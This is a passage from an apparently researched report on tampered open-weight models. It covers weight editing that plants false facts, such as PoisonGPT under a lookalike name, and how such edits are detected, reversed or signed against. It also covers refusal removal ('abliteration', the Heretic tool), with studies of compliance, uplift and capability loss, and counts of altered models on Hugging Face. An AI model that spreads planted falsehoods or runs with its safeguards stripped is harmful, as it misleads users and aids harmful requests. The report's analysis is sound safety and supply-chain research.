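A shift of 0.1 is 0.1% of the typical size where that size is 100, but ten times the typical size where it is 0.01. In one late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest typical size is more than 100 million times the smallest. The formula shows that directions with small typical sizes are fragile, but not that they hold anything important. In a practical result that is easier to interpret, Ren and colleagues found that a simple program that looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt did better than every weight-editing method in every condition they tested.

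Repeated editing is much worse. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME and MEMIT first lose earlier edits bit by bit and then break the model. In the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits made one at a time. Results from 2026 are similar:

- *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tried five pairings of model and method. After 1,000 edits, three of them scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The standard measure of editing success was still perfect, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage.
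- *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 when the edits arrived one by one, but editing all 10,000 facts together still worked.
- *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a sharp drop after only 50 edits in models that handle both images and text.

The number of edits a model can take before it degrades depends heavily on the editing method. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that protects the strongest directions in the weights from each new edit, and reports that this largely preserves general ability for up to 20,000 edits. *CRANE* (2026) studied image-and-text models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that methods which change the weights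 deeply enough to generalise also destroy the format of the written reasoning.

Looking facts up is usually a better way to keep a model up to date than editing its weights. But editing is better suited to deceiving someone, because the edit is part of the model and one may be enough, whereas the victim would have to install a lookup program separately.

### An altered model that looks like the original

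In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, of the company Mithril Security, demonstrated the problem by publishing *PoisonGPT*, a copy of GPT-J that named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and otherwise answered normally. They put it on Hugging Face under a name one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. According to a news account in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI but no mention of the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security revealed what it had done.

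The altered model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is limited evidence that the edit is hard to detect, because ToxiGen is about toxic language and would not have caught a mistake about the moon landing. But no benchmark covers every fact, and a buyer who does not know which fact changed is unlikely to test for it.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue this more generally in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*. Editing takes little compute, free libraries make it easy, and a good edit leaves the rest of the model nearly unchanged. Researchers have already used edits to insert misinformation, bias and hidden triggers, and to weaken refusals. Hosting sites let people publish modified models without checking how the models were changed. In the paper's hypothetical example, a publisher advertises a model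 as better at summarising news. The model may be better at this and also have a political slant that nobody looks for.

They answer three objections. The first is that editing makes models unusable. They reply that researchers have fixed several known failures, including most of the collapses from single ROME edits. The 2026 results show that this reply was too optimistic for thousands of edits. It is better supported for single edits, which Yang and colleagues found had only minor side effects.

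The second objection is that most people use closed models. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that their readers may never learn where a text came from. The third objection is that unedited models already contain errors and biases. Youssef and colleagues reply that existing checks look for systematic patterns, which a single targeted edit may not produce.

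Their claim that editing performs well is less well supported, because the 99.8% success rate they cite for ROME comes from a kind of test that Yang and colleagues showed inflates results. This weakness matters less for someone planting a single falsehood, who can check whether the edit worked before publishing the model. The malicious uses they list are all research demonstrations, so the paper makes a good case that malicious editing could happen but does not show how often it does.

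### Finding and reversing an edit

Anyone who has the original model can compare its weights with those of the suspect copy. If the publisher claims to have changed nothing, any difference shows that the claim is false. An edit made with ROME would appear in only one table of weights. The comparison is much less useful if the publisher says they fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning can change every weight and so make an edit hard to pick out.

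In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers used only the edited weights. They trained software on 600 examples of edited tables to name the new answer that an edit had inserted. For ROME edits, it was right 99% of the time on GPT-2 XL, 96% on Llama 3 and 91% on Qwen2.5. For AlphaEdit edits, it was right only 2–3% of the time, probably because that method leaves a fainter trace. The software also recovers only the answer, so in the case of PoisonGPT it might have produced "Yuri Gagarin", but an investigator would still have had to work out which question the edit concerned.

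The researchers reversed edits without any training by splitting the edited table into components and removing the strongest, where ROME's changes tend to concentrate. This restored the original next token for up to 94% of edits on GPT-2 XL, 80% on Llama 3 and 63% on Qwen2.5, and the repaired Llama 3 did as well as the edited one on six general tests. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) aims to undo chosen edits while keeping others, which would help if a model contained both corrections and falsehoods.

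Other detectors have the same weakness as the tracing software. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that these detectors need training for each editing method and do poorly on methods they were not trained on. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that edits can leak the information they change. An auditor could use this leak to check that a correction is what its publisher claims, and the paper recommends making such audits a standard requirement. But an attacker could use it to recover private data that an edit was meant to erase.

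### Hashes, signatures and a model's origin

A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file. Editing even one weight changes the hash, so a user who knows the hash of the real GPT-J can tell that a copy is not identical. The user still needs to get that hash from someone trustworthy.

A digital signature solves part of this problem by tying the hash to an identity. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool, developed by a group that included people from Google and NVIDIA, that signs models of any size or format. Sigstore, one of the systems the tool can use, records each signing in a public log (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J, a user who checked for EleutherAI's signature would have rejected PoisonGPT. But Mithril Security could have validly signed PoisonGPT under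 its own name.

| Check | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The copy performs about as well as the original on that test | That every fact is unchanged |
| Edit detector | Nothing for certain; it can give good evidence of edits by methods it knows | That a model is free of edits |
| File hash | The file is identical to the one that produced the published hash | Who published the file, or whether it is sound |
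| Signature | A particular signer approved these exact files | That the signer was honest, or how they made the model |
| Verified training record | Stated data and code produced these weights | That the data were accurate |

In practice, signatures protect less than they could. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signatures on download is still a manual step. Some publishers sign only the weights, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the unsigned templates that accompany them. Signing and checking the whole release would have stopped it. Compressing a model also changes its file, so the original developer's signature no longer matches and the user has to trust whoever made the compressed copy.

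A verified training record would prove the most, but it is the furthest from everyday use. Repeating the training to check a publisher's claim is usually too expensive, and Huynh and Hardouin note that hardware randomness would produce slightly different weights anyway. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that existing approaches had no efficient way to link records of the training data to the resulting models.

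Youssef and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could award a badge to publishers who declare their edits. The badge would help users find careful publishers, but someone who had planted a false fact could leave it out of the declaration.

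## What removing refusals does to a model

People who remove a model's refusals tend to advertise the change, often by putting "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the model's name, whereas anyone who plants a false fact in a model has a reason to hide it.

Much of their work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on a small part of a model's internal activity, and that suppressing this part makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They showed this in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights.

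A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the request was too vague, and found that they look related but not identical inside a model. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. Even when such a prompt suppresses the refusal, the model may still represent the request internally as harmful. Suppressing refusal also adds no knowledge, so an altered model can provide only information that the original had learned.

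### From refusing to complying

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 altered models from Hugging Face and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. Another AI model drafted the prompts and Sokhansanj edited them. They included requests for phishing scams, election misinformation, stereotypes and content that breaks European or Chinese rules, and nearly all were direct, with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 judged the answers, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied.

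If partial answers are counted, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. The rate rose from almost zero to more than 75% for harmful instructions, and it rose least for prompts about bias. Unmodified models already answered many of the prompts based on Chinese rules about deepfakes and social stability, and a European user might not consider some of those prompts dangerous.

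The study included only five unmodified models and did not pair each of the 20 altered ones with its own original, so the gap between 19.2% and 80.0% is not a true before-and-after measurement. One of the five, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the prompts, more than twice the rate of any of the other four. Many people made the altered models, using different methods that included fine-tuning and merging, so the average does not measure the effect of abliteration alone.

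Two other studies compared a model with an altered version of itself, and both altered the model for a lawful use. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses AI models to translate and summarise documents, but some models refuse to process its rulings on sexual offences. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, removed refusals from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Its refusal rate on court texts fell from 6.8% to zero. On general safety tests, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%, so it still did not comply with many of them. The team had tailored the change to court documents, which may be why it worked better there.

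In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) studied a 20-billion-weight military model adapted from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and a model might consider unsafe. The original model answered 3.0% of them. The altered version that the researchers highlight answered 69.5% and still refused 29%. A model called "uncensored" can therefore fall well short of what its modifier intended.

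The highest compliance rates come from a pilot test of 27 models that Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, announced in July in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The group collected nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were refusal-removed versions that other people had published, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Adam Hadley, the group's director, writes in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that each test was a single question, with no follow-up or jailbreak. Testers also varied the stated purpose. Across the whole pilot, compliance rose from 17% when the user admitted to a harmful aim to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

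The 100% rate comes from only one model and, if the group spread its questions evenly, about 90 answers. The effect of removing refusals also depends on how safe the model was to begin with. Two Mistral models ranked at the bottom for safety alongside the altered pair, even though nobody had removed their refusals for the test. Removing refusals from one of them would presumably change less than removing them from Falcon3, an Emirati open-weight model that ranked among the safest.

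### Compliance and uplift

A model that complies with a request may still give a useless answer. Hadley separates compliance from uplift, which is how much more an answer helps someone than ordinary public sources, such as a search engine, would. The group estimated uplift by having software run equivalent web searches for a prompt, collecting what a competent person would have found in a similar amount of time, and grading the difference between those results and the model's answer. For chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, graders also have to consider accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

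Suppose an altered model answers all 100 dangerous requests in a test. If 50 answers repeat what a search would have found and another 30 are wrong, the compliance rate is 100%, but only 20 answers provide any uplift. A model that lost some of its ability along with its refusals could therefore comply more often than the original while providing less uplift.

Tech Against Terrorism reported that about a third of all responses in the pilot gave usable uplift. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. These figures combine ordinary and altered models, so they don't show how much uplift comes from removing refusals. Measuring that would require comparing the same model before and after the change, with experts checking both sets of answers. Sokhansanj's compliance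 tests don't show it either, because they measured whether a model answered, not whether the answer would work.

Hadley thinks that focusing on technical secrets misses part of the danger. A model that reveals nothing new may still settle a hesitant person's doubts or take a violent plan seriously, and small nudges can add up over a long conversation. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher interviewed by National Public Radio, describes some altered models as having a "bubbly persona" and praising the idea of building a bomb. This is one researcher's impression, which the pilot could not test because its conversations ended after one answer.

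### Losses on ordinary tests

According to *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), modifiers advertise abliteration as surgical, meaning that it removes refusals and leaves everything else alone. Others claim that it ruins the model. Both claims have some evidence, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how thoroughly modifiers removed the refusals.

The best support for the first claim comes from Arditi and colleagues, who gave the original and altered versions of their models several standard tests, including MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), science questions and school maths. All but two of the altered models scored within the margin of error of their originals. The largest Llama 3 model they tested fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that their own Llama model's scores on general tests moved by at most one point.

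TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions in areas such as health and law, was the exception in both studies. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points in the large Llama 3 model and by 7.1 in the Swiss one. Arditi and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops because the test includes conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what models learn to refuse. This is plausible, but users who want correct answers on those subjects are still worse off.

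FitzGerald and colleagues made and tested a series of altered versions of their military model, ranging from barely to heavily changed. The losses below are relative to the original model's scores.

| Share of the veterans' questions answered | Average change on military tasks | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (original) | – | – |
| 50.2% | −1.1% | −1.5% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
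| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% (most heavily changed) | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Raising the share of questions the model answered from 3.0% to 69.5% reduced its performance on military tasks by 2%, but raising it about 24 points more reduced performance by another 12%. Further abliteration lowered both performance and the share of questions answered. FitzGerald and colleagues call abliteration a stopgap and argue that a military model should instead be trained from the start without the safety data that teaches it to refuse.

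The averages hide large differences between subjects. In a version that answered about 80% of the veterans' questions, scores on one set of combat medicine questions barely changed, but scores on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16.2%. School maths scores held steady throughout. The researchers read through the new mistakes and found no clear pattern. The model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often, which is hard for a user to notice.

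They also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) that anyone can download. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8%, but lost 12.3% on average across the general tests and 27.8% on a set of very difficult science questions. Yet it had changed very little by a common statistical measure of how far a model has drifted from its original, so a small drift score on a model's download page is weak evidence that the model kept its abilities.

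Removing refusals does not ruin most of these models, but only some of them perform as well as before, and only on some tests. Sokhansanj writes that altered models perform comparably on harmless tasks, but the study tested only unsafe prompts. It found that only 3.2% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, which rules out wholesale collapse but doesn't show that the remaining responses were correct.

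### Different decisions on the same evidence

Fafuła, an independent researcher who runs a simulated investment fund, looked for changes that ability tests would miss. He compared a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with versions that the same modifier had altered to remove refusals. Each week for 18 weeks, every model read the same analysts' notes on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and bet on whether each share price would rise or fall. Each model made every bet five times, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 overall. None of the models ever refused, so removing refusals should have made no difference.

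The altered Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. Each pair saw identical evidence, and the gap persisted in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market does not explain it. The altered models were no better at predicting prices. They followed instructions about as well as before, although the altered Gemma was somewhat less likely to name a specific event or price that would change its prediction.

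Other changes differed between the two families. On a scale from 0 to 1, average stated confidence rose by 0.109 in the altered Qwen and fell by 0.008 in the altered Gemma. Fafuła emphasizes that these changes went in opposite directions. Gemma's average fell only slightly, but its share of answers with a confidence of 0.60 or lower nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%. Qwen's time horizons also lengthened. The original chose one week, the shortest available period, about 95% of the time, and the altered version did so about 55% of the time.

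Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism in advance, so that result deserves more weight than those he found by exploring the data. A second registered prediction, about very low confidence, failed. The experiment covers only one task, in Polish, with models playing a research director. Fafuła concedes that the altered models may have become more positive or agreeable in general. This explanation would fit Hunter's description of their cheerfulness, but it remains untested.

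It is unclear whether removing refusals in particular shifted the bets, because Fafuła did not include versions with an unrelated change of similar size. Many such changes might have had the same effect. Either way, a company that replaces an original model with its altered version in a system that makes decisions should compare the two on those decisions, even if nothing in the task would ever trigger a refusal.

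### Faulty conversions and mismatched controls

Fafuła nearly published two wrong results from an early pilot, in which he compared an original model with an altered one compressed by different software. Removing refusals appeared to eliminate the model's low-confidence answers. When he repeated the comparison with uncompressed models, the altered Gemma gave low-confidence answers more often than the original. The pilot also made the models look erratic, because five runs of the same question failed to agree in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% in the final experiment.

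The second error was in the chat template, a file that most users never open. It arranges the instructions and the user's message in the format that a model needs. The altered Gemma came with an outdated template, which garbled the instructions before they reached the model. Fafuła discovered this by checking the exact text each model had received. He then discarded the altered Gemma's results and collected new ones with the original Gemma's template.

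An altered model from a hosting site may thus differ from its original in three ways: its refusals have been removed, it has been compressed, and it has been packaged with other files. Comparing it with the developer's uncompressed release measures the combined effect of all three changes. A fair test uses the same compression, template and software for both models, so that their weights differ only through the removal of refusals.

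A bad conversion could make removing refusals look more destructive than it is, or produce what looks like an interesting change in personality. This could have affected the 12.3% loss in the altered Gemma 3 model, because FitzGerald and colleagues downloaded that version from a public site instead of making it themselves. Their own series of military models is better evidence of what removal does, since they made every version from the same original. A badly converted model's faults still affect the people who run it, but a different copy might not have them.

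### Does size matter?

Larger models do not seem to retain more of their refusals. Sokhansanj found no link between size and compliance among the 20 altered models, most of which had between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. The sixth most compliant model had about 14 billion, fewer than many of the less compliant models. With so few models, from different families and modifiers, the test could have missed a modest effect.

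It is less clear whether larger models keep more of their ability, because the studies used different tests and removed refusals to different degrees, and none of them varied size while keeping the rest the same. The Swiss study might suggest that size helps, since the 70-billion-weight Llama lost almost nothing on general tests and the 12-billion-weight Gemma lost 12.3%. But a Gemma model with only 7 billion weights barely changed in the tests by Arditi and colleagues, and the 20-billion-weight military model lost between almost nothing and a third of its performance on military tasks, depending on how heavily the researchers altered it.

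There is very little evidence about removing refusals from models with more than 72 billion weights, and the most capable open-weight models are far larger. Arditi and colleagues warned in 2024 that their findings might not carry over to larger models. Hadley cites one demonstration of targeted removal on Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, but says that removal at that scale is uncertain and in many cases makes the model perform worse. When Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026, nobody outside the company could say what removal would do to it. Few people could run such a model at home, but a company with enough hardware could alter it once and offer the result to anyone with an account.

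## How altered models are copied and distributed

People who remove a model's refusals often publish the result at full size, which few home computers can run. Others shrink the files, convert them for different programs and republish them under their own accounts. According to 10a Labs, these repackaged copies outnumber the originals by more than two to one. The lack of refusals carries over to the copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how compressed models and their source models answered harmful prompts. No recognised refusal phrase appeared in 68.1% of the compressed models' answers and 71.9% of the source models' answers.

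### Why people compress models

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in a computer's memory. Its weights take up

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Many developers release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits each, the same model takes up 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Compression saves space by rounding the model's weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so rounding loses detail and usually a little accuracy. The model needs somewhat more memory than the formula gives, because most 4-bit formats store extra numbers to help approximate the original weights, and a running model also needs memory for its activations.

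Even when compressed, the largest models do not fit on home computers. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights and would need 2,000 GB at 16 bits per weight, or 500 GB at 4 bits. Longpre and colleagues note that it uses only 32 billion of its weights for any one token. This reduces the computation, but the next token may use a different 32 billion, so all the weights must still be available. A rented server with eight large graphics cards can hold the 4-bit version.

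Modifiers mostly work on models small enough for people to run. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that the distribution of model sizes peaked at 8.1 billion weights. The most common repository size was 15.8 GB, about the size of such a model stored at 16 bits per weight. Most downloads of ordinary models are also of small ones. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion weights received about 75% of the downloads.

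One original can have several copies because programs such as llama.cpp and Apple's software read different file formats. A copy may also be easier to get than the original. Some developers require people to log in and accept conditions before downloading, but Sokhansanj points out that third parties hosting the same model do not necessarily require this.

Most repackaging is unrelated to refusals. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups converting models for easier use accounted for over 22% of recent downloads across Hugging Face. Refusal-removed models are converted in the same kind of way, sometimes by the same people.

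### A census of Hugging Face

The fullest count of altered models and their copies comes from 10a Labs, which covered repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A repository is a page with its own set of files, usually for one model. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest removed safeguards and 12 that do so only in context, including terms in Chinese and Japanese. They also reviewed everything that 15 prolific modifiers had published. Together, these methods produced 17,727 candidate repositories.

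GPT-5 then classed 3,471 of the candidates as original refusal-removed models, 8,164 as repackaged copies, 547 as merges and 178 as malicious datasets. It rejected the remaining 30% as false matches. No human checked a sample of these decisions, so the error rate is unknown. Lin and colleagues, who used a different automated method, tested 84 of the models they had found and confirmed that all were uncensored.

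The 10a Labs figures also count repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, so two uploads of the same model count twice. But the search did not cover private repositories or other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

The study's 8,164 copies and 3,471 originals give an average of 2.4 copies per original, but the copies are very unevenly spread. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one modifier's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each, which leaves an average of just under two for each of the other originals. The overall ratio appears similar in the study by Lin and colleagues, who classed 8,647 of their 11,598 models as compressed versions, or about 2.9 for every other model.

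10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts making originals, and 61% of them had published a single model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all copies. The largest made 36% and takes public requests for models to convert. Another describes itself as part of the same team as the largest, so the 52% may come from only two operations. This second account converts models in bulk, and refusal-removed models are a small part of the more than 26,000 it has published.

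Sokhansanj found a similar concentration in September 2025. In that dataset, 20 of 1,303 accounts hosted 54% of the altered models and received 85.8% of the recorded downloads.

### What automation changed

Removing a model's refusals used to require a working knowledge of its internals. Heretic, a free program that appeared on GitHub in late 2025, automates the process. The head of Alice, an AI security company, told National Public Radio that senior data scientists at leading laboratories once did this work, and that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it.

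10a Labs found that modifiers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. It found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. That leaves about 106 November originals made in other ways, slightly more than the earlier monthly average, so Heretic accounts for most of the initial increase.

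Heretic explains less of what followed. Its share was 54% in the first quarter of 2026. If the share was about the same throughout, more than 150 of the 338 monthly originals came from other methods, compared with 89 before. Some of these may be unlabeled Heretic models, since 21% of all originals have no indication of the technique used and another 17% mention abliteration but no specific tool. Modifiers also had new models to work on, including Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released in February 2026.

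The increase does not appear to continue an older trend. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj reported that growth in new altered models had slowed by the summer of 2025, probably because developers were releasing fewer notable models to alter. Earlier bursts of growth had followed big releases from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

Heretic also seems to have brought in new people and kept them longer. The number of accounts that had published an original rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. Among Heretic users, 48.7% published only one model, compared with 69–75% of fine-tuning users. One account used Heretic on models from 72 different families in 79 days. Many of the models published at this pace may be ones that nobody needs, even though they raise the count.

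Modifiers choose models that are popular in general. Models of Chinese origin made up 1% of new repositories of altered models in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed between 43% and 51% since. Most of these derive from Alibaba's Qwen. Lambert and Brand found that, over a similar period, Qwen's share of all new fine-tunes and other adaptations, most of them unrelated to refusals, rose from 1% to 69%. Modifiers therefore do not appear to have chosen Chinese models because their safeguards were especially weak.

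### From models to applications

Most people can't do much with a model file until someone builds it into a program. 10a Labs searched GitHub for such programs and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to a model with its refusals removed.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared, so Heretic cannot have started it.

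10a Labs connects the growth with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama's registry, which had matured by mid-2025, holds already compressed models that a user can download and start with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the 1,643 applications, and a direct download from Hugging Face appears in those for 14%. A single family of altered models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default.

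The timing alone is weak evidence, because applications built on ordinary models probably multiplied in 2025 too, and AI coding tools made small programs quicker to write. The 43% figure is stronger evidence, because it reflects where developers tell their users to get a model.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

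The ambiguous group is very broad because harmless applications have no group of their own, although 16% of the total are tools for processing documents and 37% are general chatbots. The boundary of the malicious group is also unclear, since people who test a company's security with its permission need hacking tools too. As with the models, no human checked the classification. Most of these projects are small, with about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each. Only nine are dedicated malware generators.

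Some applications let people use an altered model without running it themselves. 10a Labs found 110 that mention the messaging service Telegram, where a person can message an altered model like any other contact. One commercial AI service also commissioned its own altered version of a Mistral model and sells access to it, and volunteers on Hugging Face have published 73 repackaged copies. Commercial hosting was still unusual in October 2025, when Sokhansanj checked the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to models, and found one that was uncensored.

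### Why the published counts differ

Estimates of the number of altered models range from a few hundred to more than 15,000. They cover different dates and use different criteria for which models to count.

| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 | 2024 | Models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated, as National Public Radio reported |
| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | The same listing |
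| 11,598 | To March 2025 | Models that Lin and colleagues judged to lack safeguards, including compressed copies and models that never had any |
| 8,608 | September 2025 | Repositories that matched the keywords in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, including copies |
| 3,471 | March 2026 | Originals only, by 10a Labs |
| 12,360 | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets, by 10a Labs |
| More than 15,000 | Continuously updated | Every version that one online catalogue has found, including copies |

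The rise from 600 to over 6,000 is the best evidence of growth because both numbers come from the same site's listing. The numbers cover only abliterated models, so they provide little information about fine-tuned ones.

The figure from Lin and colleagues is large for its date because their definition is broad. Only 548 of the models they counted were originals made by abliteration. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is the unmodified Mistral 7B, which was released without safeguards. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay" and "unlock", which bring in models whose makers may never have changed how the model refuses requests.

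The online catalogue also applies "abliterated" to fine-tuned and repackaged models, so its total is comparable with 12,360, not 3,471. Different counting dates may explain part of the remaining gap. In early 2026 people uploaded roughly 900 to 1,100 altered models and copies a month, and at that rate the 10a Labs total would have passed 15,000 within about three months.

The most useful count of separately altered models is 3,471, although it is now out of date. The larger totals are better for judging how easily someone can find a version that runs on a particular computer. Lambert and Brand exclude repackaged copies when they count the descendants of ordinary models, because including them would greatly inflate the counts for small, popular models.

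All these counts are small compared with Hugging Face as a whole, which held more than 2 million models in September 2025. Sokhansanj's 8,608 made up about 0.4% of that total. That share probably understates the importance of the altered models, because the 2 million include image and speech models and many uploads that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues excluded about a million models with fewer than 200 downloads each, which together accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads.

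Altered models still look like a niche when compared by downloads, which are a fairer measure. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the whole set, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million. Lambert and Brand report that people and programs downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times in February 2026 alone.

### Downloads and users

Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so 43 million downloads do not mean 43 million people. Lambert and Brand explain that automated tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the totals, especially for small models. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time they start a new one. Longpre and colleagues report that automatic tests for vLLM, the engine EasySteer runs on, keep downloading a small Meta model that few people now use.

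Download counts can also understate use, because a company may download a model once, keep the file and serve it to thousands of customers. Suppose a programmer's test downloads a model every time someone changes the code, 500 times in a year, while a chatbot company downloads the same model once and serves it to 10,000 customers. The site would record 500 downloads from the programmer and one from the company.

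Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records, so they could limit the count to one download per user per day. They also tried counting only downloads made within a year of a model's release, before automatic requests dominate the total. They still describe downloads as at best a proxy for real use. Sokhansanj had only the public totals, which were missing for 837 of the 8,608 repositories.

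The errors may partly cancel out when researchers compare models. Lambert and Brand found that download counts broadly agreed with the other available measures of use on which ordinary models were popular. This is less certain for altered models, which people often choose because they want to run them privately. No public record shows how many people use a model on their own computer, or how often.

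### When an original disappears

10a Labs argues that removing an original model does not meaningfully reduce its availability, because the copies remain. It infers this from the number of copies. A direct test would count how many copies survive of originals that have disappeared.

The average of 2.4 copies per model doesn't settle whether the claim is right, because the copies may be unevenly spread. If one model in ten had 24 copies and the other nine had none, the average would still be 2.4, but deleting the originals would remove nine of the ten models completely. The true pattern is probably less extreme. The claim is likely to be right for popular models, which attract many copies, and wrong for some obscure models.

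All 8,164 copies in the 10a Labs count were on Hugging Face, so the site that deleted an original could in principle delete them too. Many are labeled with the model they came from, which makes them easier to find, although 10a Labs could not trace the base model of 6.3% of its entries.

Copies on other sites are harder to deal with. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they studied had spread from Hugging Face to at least one of five other platforms. Their list includes ordinary releases such as Mistral 7B, which many sites carry, so the share could be lower for models with refusals removed. Ollama's registry is also separate from Hugging Face.

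The one large disappearance came after 10a Labs had collected its data, when one of the three biggest repackaging accounts vanished from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, about 11% of the total. It is unclear whether the site or the owner removed the account. 10a Labs writes that the models persist as copies elsewhere but doesn't say how many. This case also differs from the one in the argument, because the account belonged to a repackager, not to the person who made the originals. Other repackagers could convert any original that was still online again, and the largest repackagers have automated much of the conversion.

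If a model's original is lost and only compressed copies survive, nobody can recover the exact full-size weights, because rounding discards information. Anyone who wants to fine-tune or merge the model then has to start from a less precise version. There is demand for full-size files. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that more than half of the altered models were in llama.cpp's format, but uncompressed ones were the most downloaded. The study counted a model as uncompressed if its page showed no sign of compression, so some of those may have been compressed.

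A lost altered model is also easier to replace than it used to be. As long as the original developer's model is online, someone can use Heretic to make a new version with refusals removed, which may differ from the lost one but serve the same purpose. Heretic's developer told National Public Radio that he is working to keep the program available in case sites such as Hugging Face take abliterated models down.

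Removal may still reduce use. The figures on applications show that developers mostly chose models that were easy to install, even though thousands of others were available. Someone determined to get a particular altered model could probably find a surviving copy, but a developer choosing from the models Ollama lists would be more likely to pick a different one.

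## Who uses these tools and models, and for what

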